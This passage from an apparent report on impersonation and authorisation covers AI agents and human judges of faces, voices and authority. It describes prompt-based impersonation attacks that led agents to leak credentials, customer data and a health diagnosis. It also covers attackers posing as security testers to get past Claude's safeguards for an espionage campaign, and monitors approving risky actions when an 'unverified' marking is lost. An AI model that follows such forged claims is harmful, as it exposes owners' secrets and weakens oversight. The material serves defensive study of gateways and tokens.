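The study's results are also a reason for caution about role probes. Leong's probes identified the source of a passage with 97.5% to 100% accuracy in four open models, but they were already nearly perfect at the first layer, before much processing, and fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers. In a stricter test, a probe could separate two phrasings of the same source as easily as two different sources.

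These probes may therefore detect formatting and wording rather than any internal judgment about who is speaking. Ye and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using identical passages.

### A search that arrived at impersonation

The impostors described so far followed plans that researchers had made in advance. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had a language model develop the attacks. One agent held private information about a person, and another tried to obtain it through simulated email, messaging and other applications. After each round of conversations, the language model analyzed the results and rewrote the attacker's instructions. Once it had found a strong attack, it rewrote the defender's instructions in the same way.

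Zhang and Yang scored each private item by how soon the defender revealed it:

score = 1 − log(n) / log(n + 1)

where n is the number of actions the defender had taken by then, including the one that revealed the item. An item revealed in the first action scores 1, in the second 0.37 and in the third 0.21. An item that stays private scores 0. The table shows the average scores as percentages for five scenarios, with GPT-4.1-mini running all the agents:

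| Attacker's method | Defender's instructions | Leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Protect privacy in general | 3.4% |
| Claim that the person has consented, and that the matter is urgent | Protect privacy in general | 76.0% |
| Claim consent and urgency | Get the person's own confirmation first | 2.5% |
| Send a forged confirmation in the person's name | Get the person's own confirmation first | 42.2% |
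| Send a forged confirmation in the person's name | Verify the sender at every step, and contact the person if necessary | 7.1% |

Nobody told the attacker to impersonate anyone. Impersonation became useful after the defender began asking for the person's own confirmation, because the instructions required a confirmation but didn't require checking who had sent it.

The forged messages came from the attacker's own email account, so the sender's address showed that they were forged. Ash had no stored account number to compare with, but these agents had the address and still relied on the name in the text. Giving agents the right information therefore helps only if they use it.

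The results depended on the defending model. With GPT-4.1 as the defender, the forged confirmation scored only 6.8%, and the final instructions reduced this to zero. But the search had tuned the attack to GPT-4.1-mini, and a separate search against GPT-4.1 also found serious weaknesses. With GPT-4.1-nano, the final instructions lowered the score only from 17.1% to 16.1%. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models can't reliably follow such a detailed procedure.

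The defence worked better on new scenarios. Across 100 of them, adapted versions of the forged confirmation scored 17.6% to 32.4% against the earlier instructions and 2.9% to 4.9% against the final ones. Another round of search did not find a more effective attack, though a longer search or a human attacker might still find one.

Zhang and Yang also tried the forged confirmation outside the simulation. They had GPT-5.1 handle a live Outlook account in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, and tried to obtain a person's mental-health diagnosis from it. The attack succeeded in 3 of 5 trials, and in the other two the agent flagged the supposed consent as suspicious. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the weakness isn't limited to the simulated email program.

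### Emails from a colleague and forms on a website

*Phishing for Lobsters* describes a small test by Varonis, which sells data-security products and so has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. Its researchers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox and gave it fake company data. According to it-daily's *Susceptible to phishing attacks*, they ran four phishing simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using either default instructions or strict ones with explicit rules for detecting phishing and verifying identity.

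The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* reports that the agent caught fake gift-card links and malicious apps that asked for account access, but failed when the attacker posed as a colleague. In one simulation, a casual email from "Dan" asked for the login details of a test system, and the agent sent cloud access keys, database passwords and server access to an outside Gmail address. It also gave away an export of data on 247 customers.

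A harmful link often contains signs of danger, such as an address that doesn't match the company's name, but a request from a colleague may look ordinary, and the danger lies in who receives the answer. The outside Gmail address was a warning, but the agent would have had to compare it with the real Dan's address. Four simulations are too few to show how often agents fail this way. None of them tested the same request from an unnamed stranger, so it isn't clear how much the name "Dan" contributed. Leong's casual-request control suggests that the name may not have been essential.

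Agents that browse and fill in forms face a similar problem with websites. An imitation shop or login page can copy a company's logo, colours and layout exactly, but it can't use the company's web domain unless the attacker takes control of that domain. The domain recorded by the browser is therefore much stronger evidence of the site's identity than the page's appearance. An agent that works mainly from screenshots may give the appearance too much weight.

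An agent may also give away secrets when a page makes no effort to look trustworthy. *Phishing the agent* (2026), by Okta, which sells identity-management software, tested an agent on a mock website with a form that asked for an email address. The agent entered its stored email address, password, API key (a secret that gives a program access to a service) and an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. It ran on an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety restrictions, so the result may not apply to ordinary commercial agents. Checking the site's identity would address only part of this failure, because the form hadn't asked for most of what the agent revealed. The agent also needed a limit on which secrets it could enter.

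### Attackers who posed as security testers

Attackers have also used a false identity in a real operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes suspicious activity that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

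According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's report, the attackers got past Claude's safety features by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* also reports that the attackers posed as legitimate penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems at its request to find weaknesses. The human operators' main role was to approve major escalations, and the attack breached some of its high-value targets.

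The operators were Claude's actual user but lied about their profession and the purpose of the work, so even a perfect system for recognising roles would not have exposed them. The account also can't show how much the lie contributed, since there is no comparable operation in which the attackers made the same requests without it.

Claude had little chance of verifying the claim from the conversation alone. An attacker can easily copy the way genuine testers describe their work, so the description barely helps tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Refusing everyone who makes the claim would also shut out the people whose job is to find security flaws before attackers do.

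Even proof that the operators worked for a real security firm would not have settled whether Claude should help, because a penetration test is legitimate only if the target has agreed to it. The operators would also have needed permission from each of the roughly 30 organisations they attacked.

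## Checking identity outside the model

An agent can't tell who is making a request from its wording. A separate program can do better because it has access to things an outsider can't choose, such as the account number that would have exposed the false "Chris" on Discord. Authentication stops most outsiders from posing as somebody else, but a properly authenticated sender can still be mistaken or under an attacker's control.

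### One request, from arrival to payment

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use the example of a $100 expense reimbursement. Suppose an agent handles such payments for a company, and a manager approves one by filling in a form in the company's chat service. The request could then go through four steps:

1. The chat service delivers the form with the manager's account number. A gateway, which is an ordinary program outside the model, looks up the number in a list that the agent can't edit, and attaches the result to the message.
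2. The gateway checks the company's rules, which let this manager approve expenses of up to $500 for her own staff. It creates a permission token for one payment of up to $100 to one employee within the next ten minutes. The model never sees this token.
3. The model reads the message and the receipt, then calls the payment tool with an amount and a payee.
4. A second check compares the amount and payee in that call with the token. If they match, the payment goes through and the token stops working.

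The last check blocks a payment to a different account even if a forged receipt leads the model to attempt it.

Another program may have no chat account, so the gateway needs a different way to authenticate its messages. Leong built such a system for an agent's memory records, using a standard method called HMAC:

tag = HMAC(secret key, record)

Like a digital signature, the tag depends on the exact record and a secret key. But the same key makes and checks the tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A timestamp and a single-use number in the record stop an attacker from resending an old record.

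The form makes the example easier than many real cases, because the gateway can copy the payee and amount into the token. If the manager had written "please sort out Sam's expenses", something would have to interpret the sentence first. A language model could do it, but then a misreading or a prompt injection could affect the token. A broad token avoids interpretation but permits more unwanted actions.

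### Leong's sandbox test

Leong tested the tags and tokens together in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real files to delete. The 1,350 trials covered GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each trial, Leong compared the files with a list made beforehand, so the results didn't depend on the gate's log.

| Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The gateway rejected all 750 before any model saw them |
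| Attacker's request in a validly tagged record, no token | 150 | Models tried to delete files in 105 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt |
| The same, with a token, but the target is outside its scope | 108 | Models tried in 74 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt |
| The same, with the target inside the token's scope | 42 | Models deleted files in 31 trials |
| Deletion that the owner had approved | 150 | Models deleted files in 120 trials |
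| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | Models used at least one tool in 146 trials |

No trial removed a file outside a token's scope, but that result depended on a careful check of file paths. In 36 trials, the target was a link inside the permitted folder that pointed to a folder outside it. An earlier version of the check looked only at the text of the path and would have allowed all 34 attempts to use the link. Those attempts would have removed files outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials.

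The 750 rejections show that the program works as designed, but not how often a determined attacker would fail. A correct program rejects a wrong tag every time, so repeating the test can reveal a bug but not whether an attacker could steal the key or bypass the check. Leong did not test stolen keys, leaked tokens or attacks that exploit the delay between a check and the action.

The gate also protects only the tools it controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that wasn't on the gate's list. The tool did nothing in the sandbox, but on a real computer it might have been another way to delete files. Similarly, tags on memory records don't protect against a false instruction in a web page or another tool's output.

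A further 473 attacks exposed one mistake. The program accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future as fresh, because it calculated a negative age and treated that as recent. An attacker would have needed the secret key to exploit this, and Leong corrected it. But 440 of the 473 attacks never reached the gate, so only 33 tested it.

The 31 deletions within scope had a different cause. The records in those trials had valid tags even though an attacker had written the requests in them. This could happen if, for example, a program that imports emails tags everything it stores in the agent's memory. The tag proves that the importer stored the email, but not that the owner wants what the email requests. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority acts through a program that has it. The gate allowed the deletions because the token covered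 those files. When Leong allowed the models longer outputs, the number of deletions within scope rose from 31 to 36 of 42.

Checking incoming messages but not actions would leave another gap. In a separate experiment, Leong gave 37 models prewritten conversations containing attacks, then replaced the attacker's text with a notice that verification had failed. The average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. However, in one scenario GPT-4.1-mini still called the deletion tool every time, although the only remaining request was to proceed with scheduled maintenance. A gate on the tool would have blocked the call unless a valid token authorized the deletion.

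### True and false claims from a verified sender

Zhu and colleagues studied how authentication affects a model's decisions. Each task came in two versions with the same text but a different hidden fact. For example, an expense had actually been approved in one version but not in the other. The model could take a protected action, such as paying, or a safer one, such as asking for verification.

In an experiment with 24 tasks, researchers added a claim that the sender was authenticated and had delegated authority. When the claim was false, it raised the rate at which Claude chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points, and the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron model by 33 to 38 points. The increases were similar when the claim was true.

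The two versions had identical text, so no model could have told them apart, and the equal increases result from the design rather than from a failure of judgment. The experiment does measure how much more the models relied on an authenticated claim. That extra reliance makes sense if authenticated approvals are usually correct, but it also gives an attacker more to gain from taking over an approver's account.

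The experiment combined proof of identity with delegated authority, so it can't show which of the two mattered. A later test of 60 tasks covered identity alone. Claude never chose the protected action on a false claim, and the Llama model chose it 98.3% of the time, whether or not the sender's identity was marked as verified. With that marking, Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero, but it also acted much less often on true claims. It acted 83.3% of the time when the message carried details unrelated to authority, so it may have been responding to the message's format.

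The model's choice matters less if a gate checks the proof of approval. Zhu and colleagues' gate accepts a proof only if it refers to the exact action requested, is recent enough and has signatures from enough of the right people. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but the gate blocked every request. A false claim that an expense was approved could still pass with a valid proof from a compromised signer, because the gate cannot independently check whether the approval happened.

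Requiring more signatures makes such a proof harder to obtain. The measure that Zhu and colleagues use is the "authority cut", the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is one if any of three managers can approve a payment and two if the payment needs two of them. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of getting control of any one manager's key, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is

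1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

and the chance of at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Requiring a second signature therefore makes a false approval about twenty times less likely. The benefit shrinks if the thefts aren't independent, for example, if all three managers fall for the same phishing email or keep their keys on the same server.

### When "unverified" gets lost

If an agent summarises a signed message for another agent, the signature doesn't cover the summary, so the second agent has to trust the first one's account of the message. The summary can also omit a warning that a claim is unverified.

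Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens then. A monitor, a language model that approves or rejects other agents' actions, judged 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. These would be legitimate with proper authorisation. Hu kept the action the same and changed only the note about authorisation. The table gives average approval for some of the 11 monitors:

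| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim with no marking | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

All five models treated a claim with no marking almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5 14B approved 75.1% of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation but only 8.9% when a claim was marked "unverified", so the word seems to have worked as a general warning. Llama also approved fewer harmless requests when the marking was present, 40% instead of 70%. Mistral approved everything that came with a claim, whether or not anyone had verified it.

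The warning often disappears even without an attacker. Hu found that summarisers lost it in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that shorten notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and monitor, losing the warning raised approval of risky actions from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. The monitors also stopped rejecting harmless requests, which they had done 47% to 100% of the time when the warning was intact.

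Better summaries didn't solve the problem. When Hu used a summariser that kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions, possibly because a summary can keep that wording without linking it to the claim it qualifies. For instance, a note may say that an action is authorised and within policy, then say separately that verification isn't available. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims didn't work reliably either, because some still approved them and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

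Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that it doesn't depend on wording. A gate like Leong's goes further by checking for a valid token and ignoring the summaries. A lost warning might still lead the monitor to approve an action, but it couldn't create the token.

### Approving a malicious agent

Someone has to decide which agents get permissions, and an attacker can target that decision. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes such an attack on Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing the identities of AI agents. Microsoft describes a "blueprint" in this system as a template for creating agents and setting how they authenticate.

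According to IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio*, the attacker makes a malicious blueprint in their own Microsoft environment, then sends someone at the target organisation a link asking them to approve it. Approval creates a local entry for the blueprint, with permission to create agents inside the organisation. The attacker can then use the blueprint's original credentials to create up to 250 agent identities and obtain access tokens for them. These identities may inherit the blueprint's permissions, and some inherited permissions did not appear in the administrator's portal.

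The attacker doesn't need to steal an employee's password or forge a signature. The system correctly identifies the attacker's agent as one the organisation has approved, but the organisation should not have approved it. The attacker can give the agent a harmless-sounding name, so an employee may take it for an ordinary part of the company's software. BluePhishing was a demonstration, and Proofpoint did not report any criminal use of it.

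But criminals have exploited the same weakness in other forms of consent. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks of its launch in February 2026. Victims entered a code on a genuine Microsoft page and completed their usual login, including the second factor. They thought this was routine, but it gave the attacker a valid token for their email and files. A second factor can't prevent this, because the real user supplies it.

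Even an honest agent supplier can become a weak point. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that the blueprint holds the credentials while the agents hold the permissions. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore access all its agents in every organisation that uses them.

### What agent-identity standards would prove

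Microsoft's system is one company's answer, but agents from different companies will need a common way to identify themselves. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper on the subject, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It isn't a standard yet. In the paper, NIST proposes a project to adapt existing access management to agents and asks companies and government bodies how to identify, authenticate and control them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announces a November talk on NIST's next steps.

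If organisations extend their existing access management in this way, a successful check would prove that an organisation had registered the agent and given it certain permissions. Actions would also be easier to trace to a particular agent. But a BluePhishing agent would pass the check too, because the organisation had approved it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a narrower problem under the name Web Bot Auth. Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by a name their software supplies, which any program can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its web requests with its operator's key. A valid signature would prove that the request came from a holder of that key, so a shop could distinguish a well-known company's shopping agent from an imitation. The signature alone wouldn't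 prove which customer the agent was working for, or that the customer had agreed to the purchase.

### What the checks cost

Strict checks also stop legitimate requests. In another of Leong's tests, a filter based on the labelled source of each request cut attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. The sandbox gate was much less restrictive. The owner's approved deletions went ahead in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures came from a limit on output length, and raising it increased the figure to 144. The gate allowed these deletions because the sandbox had issued a token for each one beforehand. In practice, someone has to specify what each token allows, and any legitimate action they leave out will fail.

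The operator also has to give a key to every program that is allowed to write to the agent's memory, replace keys regularly and cancel any that leak. Leong's prototype used temporary keys and did none of this. Tags on individual records also can't reveal that a record is missing. If an attacker deleted the record containing an instruction to preserve a folder, the remaining records would still pass the check.

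Stolen credentials can be hard to cancel. In November 2026, attackers used stolen login tokens to register 468 devices of their own at 305 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026). Registering a device gave them another token, which kept working after the victim changed their password and could satisfy rules admitting only registered devices. Administrators had to delete the device to remove the access. Microsoft's own security product was connected for 47 of the victims and raised an alarm for 25 of them. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens limit the damage, but they also lead to more approval requests, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

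Some senders, such as new customers and job applicants, have no account with the company and so no credential to show. An agent that drops every unsigned message can't answer them. The company can let the agent use these messages as information without issuing a token for any sensitive action. A false message could still lead the agent to give a wrong answer, but it couldn't authorise a payment.

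An owner who has lost their account and has no spare security key is harder to help, because they need their old permissions back. Staff often have to decide whether to believe the caller.

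## How people are fooled by faces, voices and claims of authority

When a locked-out owner calls, a help-desk employee can compare the caller's face with an identity card, listen for a familiar voice, or rely on the job title the caller gives. Psychologists have tested how well people judge each of these signs, in some cases using people who do so professionally.

### Matching a stranger's face to a photograph

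People recognise faces they know even in blurred or badly lit pictures, but they are worse with strangers' faces than many assume. Photographs of one person vary a great deal with the light, the angle, the camera and the person's age. Someone who knows a face has learned from seeing it vary which differences to ignore. Someone who doesn't know it can't tell whether two different-looking pictures show the same person. In a 2011 experiment, Jenkins and colleagues gave British volunteers 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to sort the pictures by person. The volunteers typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch viewers who knew the faces nearly always made two.

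*Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Students came up to their desks one at a time and handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph for up to ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student. About half the photographs showed someone else. The students didn't know whether the photograph would be of them, so their behaviour couldn't give the answer away.

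The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones, so an officer's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.14, or about 6.7. Real impostors would probably do better than these students. The valid photographs were only a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be years old, and the researchers had to choose each false photograph from only 17 people of the same sex. A criminal can look for a closer match or change their appearance to fit the picture.

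The officers in the study had done the job for more than eight years on average, and some for over twenty, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of three tests. On a standard face-matching test, they scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. In another test, they compared new photographs with older ones and did about as well as students but took much longer.

White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. An impostor who gets a passport has no reason to report the mistake. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Some officers made no errors and others scored below 70%, where guessing would give 50%, so the researchers recommend choosing staff for their ability to compare faces.

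Software doesn't remove the problem if a person makes the final decision. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a recognition program listed faces similar to a passport applicant's, and participants had to decide whether any of them matched the applicant. Untrained students made errors on more than half the lists, and passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better.

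These errors matter most when the document is genuine. According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, the use of fraudulently obtained genuine passports is a key enabler of organised crime at the UK border. Inspecting the paper or chip won't expose someone travelling on another person's real passport. The officer has to notice that the face doesn't match the photo, and nobody knows how many such travellers get through.

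### Faces that belong to nobody

An impostor who needs a face for an online profile can generate one. In Miller, Steward and colleagues' *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), 124 White American adults each looked at 100 White faces and decided which were human. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, Nvidia's image generator. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the photographs. They evidently saw some difference between the two kinds of picture, but interpreted it the wrong way round.

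Their explanation starts from the idea that people judge a face by how far it departs from an average one. A generator learns from a large collection of photographs, in which near-average features are the most common, and it may produce such features even more often than they occur in life. An average-looking face seems familiar, which viewers may take as a sign that it is real. StyleGAN2's training pictures were about 69% White, which may explain why the effect depended on race. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that participants had judged White generated faces to be human more often than White photographs (69.5% against 52.2%). For other faces, both figures were about 51%.

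Participants who mistook more generated faces for humans tended to be more confident in their answers about those faces. Such people are unlikely to look for further evidence before trusting a profile.

Later studies used newer generators, and the results depend heavily on the generator. The table shows the share of pictures that participants thought were real.

| Study | Source of the generated faces | Generated faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
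|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E, invented people | 80% | 62% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E, celebrities | 68% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 43% | 74% |

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT make a counterpart for each real photograph, with a similar background and lighting. They then adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of the generated pictures to match, so participants couldn't rely on image quality. The Adobe Firefly faces that Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* were easier to spot. Participants saw each face for less than three seconds but correctly classified 65.5% of the Firefly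 faces and photographs combined. Those who paid more attention to unnaturally smooth skin tended to do better.

ChatGPT's image generator and Firefly are both diffusion models, a newer design than StyleGAN2, so newer technology doesn't by itself make faces more or less convincing. How the pictures were prepared also matters, and the three studies used different participants. The photographs in three of the four rows came from the same public collection, yet the share that participants judged real ranged from 51% to 74%. People's trust in a genuine photograph may therefore depend partly on which fakes they see alongside it.

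People did better in a much larger test. According to *What you see is not what you get anymore*, more than 50,000 people judged a mix of authentic pictures and ones made by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Firefly and similar generators. They correctly classified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the authentic ones. The set included full-length figures and group scenes, which give a generator more chances to make visible mistakes than a single portrait does.

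Averaged over many studies, people detect deepfakes only slightly better than by guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. An earlier review of 56 papers, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), has a preprint whose title begins *As good as chance*. Results varied widely across the 36 studies of still faces, so the 56.1% average may not hold for faces made by future generators.

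Participants in nearly all of these experiments are also told to expect fakes, whereas people looking at a profile picture or answering a video call usually get no such warning. Ivory and colleagues point out that detection may therefore be worse outside the laboratory.

### Super-recognisers and a five-minute lesson

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether they are also good at detecting faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, and whether a lesson of about five minutes helps. The lesson covered typical errors in generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline, and included ten practice faces with feedback.

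Counting how many fakes people catch isn't enough to measure the benefit, because someone who simply says "fake" more often will catch more of them. The researchers therefore calculated sensitivity as well:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of photographs called fake)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell photographs from fakes, and a negative value means that they answer "fake" more often for photographs than for fakes.

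| Group | Fakes caught | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, after the lesson | 64% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary participants, after the lesson | 51% | −0.07 |

The lesson raised sensitivity (d′) by a similar amount in ordinary participants and super-recognisers. But ordinary participants without the lesson did so much worse than chance that those who took it only reached chance. Trained super-recognisers did better than chance, but their d′ of 0.74 and the share of fakes they caught imply that they still called more than a third of the real photographs fake. The trained and untrained groups were different people, so the study doesn't show how much any one person improved.

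The lesson also depends on the generated faces having visible errors. An impostor can produce many faces and discard those with strange teeth, and a better generator makes fewer such mistakes. In Stockner and colleagues' analysis, experiments that tried to improve detection averaged 62.2% accuracy, which is still too low for deciding who gets access to an account.

### Knowing the face does not expose the fake

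Familiarity with a face makes it much easier to match two photographs, but it did not protect people against generated pictures in a study by Kramer and colleagues. The researchers used pictures of 100 celebrities and asked participants how well they knew each face. From the least to the most familiar faces, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from 59% to 79% for real photographs but fell slightly, from 34% to 29%, for generated pictures.

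A viewer who knows a face well accepts many different pictures of it, including good imitations. Recognizing the face shows whom a picture resembles, but not whether it is a real photograph. Face recognition software has the same limitation, so its developers add a separate check for copies.

Having real photographs for comparison helped. When Kramer and colleagues placed two labelled real photographs of the celebrity beside the doubtful picture, participants recognised 56% of the generated pictures as generated, up from 32%. They also became somewhat more suspicious of real pictures, and overall accuracy rose only from 52% to 58%.

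### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. Voters could have checked the message with an election office, but we don't know how many did.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used one company's software to clone the voices of 220 speakers and tested 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same person" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83% of pairs with a real speaker and their clone, and 11% of pairs from two different but similar-sounding speakers.

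If we treat these medians as probabilities, recognising a voice has a likelihood ratio of about 9 (1/0.11) against a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 (1/0.83) against a clone. A familiar-sounding voice on the telephone was decent evidence of identity when impostors had to imitate the voice themselves, but it is now weak evidence if the caller could have obtained a recording.

The other group heard single clips and knew that some were artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips and spontaneous speech made the task easier, so an impostor benefits from keeping a message short and scripted. These listeners didn't know the speakers personally, so the study can't show how well a clone would fool a close relative.

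Ivory and colleagues also tested ElevenLabs voice clones mixed with real voices, and participants classified only 54.0% of the clips correctly. They were slightly worse than chance at knowing which of their answers about voices were right. Skill with faces did not reliably predict skill with voices, so an organisation can't assume that staff who are good at spotting one kind of fake will spot the other.

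Unlike StyleGAN2 faces, cloned voices don't seem to be more convincing than real ones, as the title of *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* indicates. Training people to detect artificial voices has had little success so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices, but they still couldn't tell them from real ones.

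### An unknown doctor on the telephone

A caller can impersonate someone without copying their voice if the listener has never heard it. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned nurses on 22 hospital wards, introduced himself as a doctor and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the box's label. He said he would sign the order when he arrived. The capsules were harmless, and an observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

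Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, although the order broke several rules. The hospitals didn't allow doctors to prescribe by telephone, the drug wasn't on the approved list and the dose was twice the limit. Yet when the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 student nurses and asked what they would do, 10 of the nurses and all of the students said they would refuse.

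The nurses accepted an identity claim without evidence, and they followed an order that even a genuine doctor wasn't allowed to give. Calling back through the hospital switchboard would have addressed the first mistake, and reading the label would have addressed the second. The experiment can't show how much the false identity contributed, because Hofling and colleagues had no comparison group that received the same order from a real, familiar doctor.

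Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with three changes. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. The dose was again far too high. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give it.

The caller's identity was, if anything, more believable in the second experiment, yet far fewer nurses obeyed. They knew enough about Valium to recognise that the dose was dangerous, and they could ask someone else. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the decade between the experiments. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, but the comparison does show that a convincing name is not enough when people can judge the order for themselves.

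Obedience can be high even when nobody doubts who is giving the orders. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed a researcher's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. The shocks were fake, but the researcher really was in charge of the experiment, so even a perfect identity check would have changed nothing. The participants needed grounds to refuse a legitimate authority, which is a question of authorisation.

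### A guard's uniform

In a 1974 study, Leonard Bickman tested whether clothing could make people obey someone with no real authority. Men dressed in civilian clothes, as a milkman or as a guard stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and told them to pick up a paper bag, give a coin to a stranger for a parking meter, or move away from a bus stop. About three-quarters of people obeyed the guard, just under half obeyed the milkman and fewer than a third obeyed the civilian.

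Pedestrians could hardly have checked whether the guard was genuine, but they didn't need to, because even a real guard has no right to make a passer-by pay for somebody else's parking. People obeyed the guard much more often than the man in a milkman's uniform, so the effect didn't come from uniforms in general.

In a second experiment, the guard sometimes walked away after giving the order. People obeyed him about as often as when he stayed to watch, so fear of being caught doesn't explain their behaviour well. Bickman concluded that they probably saw the guard's orders as legitimate. However, students who answered a questionnaire about the same situations didn't rate the guard as more legitimate than the others. As with Hofling's nurses, people's answers were a poor guide to how people respond to authority.

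### A video call full of colleagues

A fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024 combined false faces, false voices and a claim of authority. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million, before he contacted head office and learned that nobody there had asked for the money.

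Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and there was little or no conversation with the employee. Asking a question that required an unrehearsed answer might have exposed them, although this test is less reliable against software that can animate a face live.

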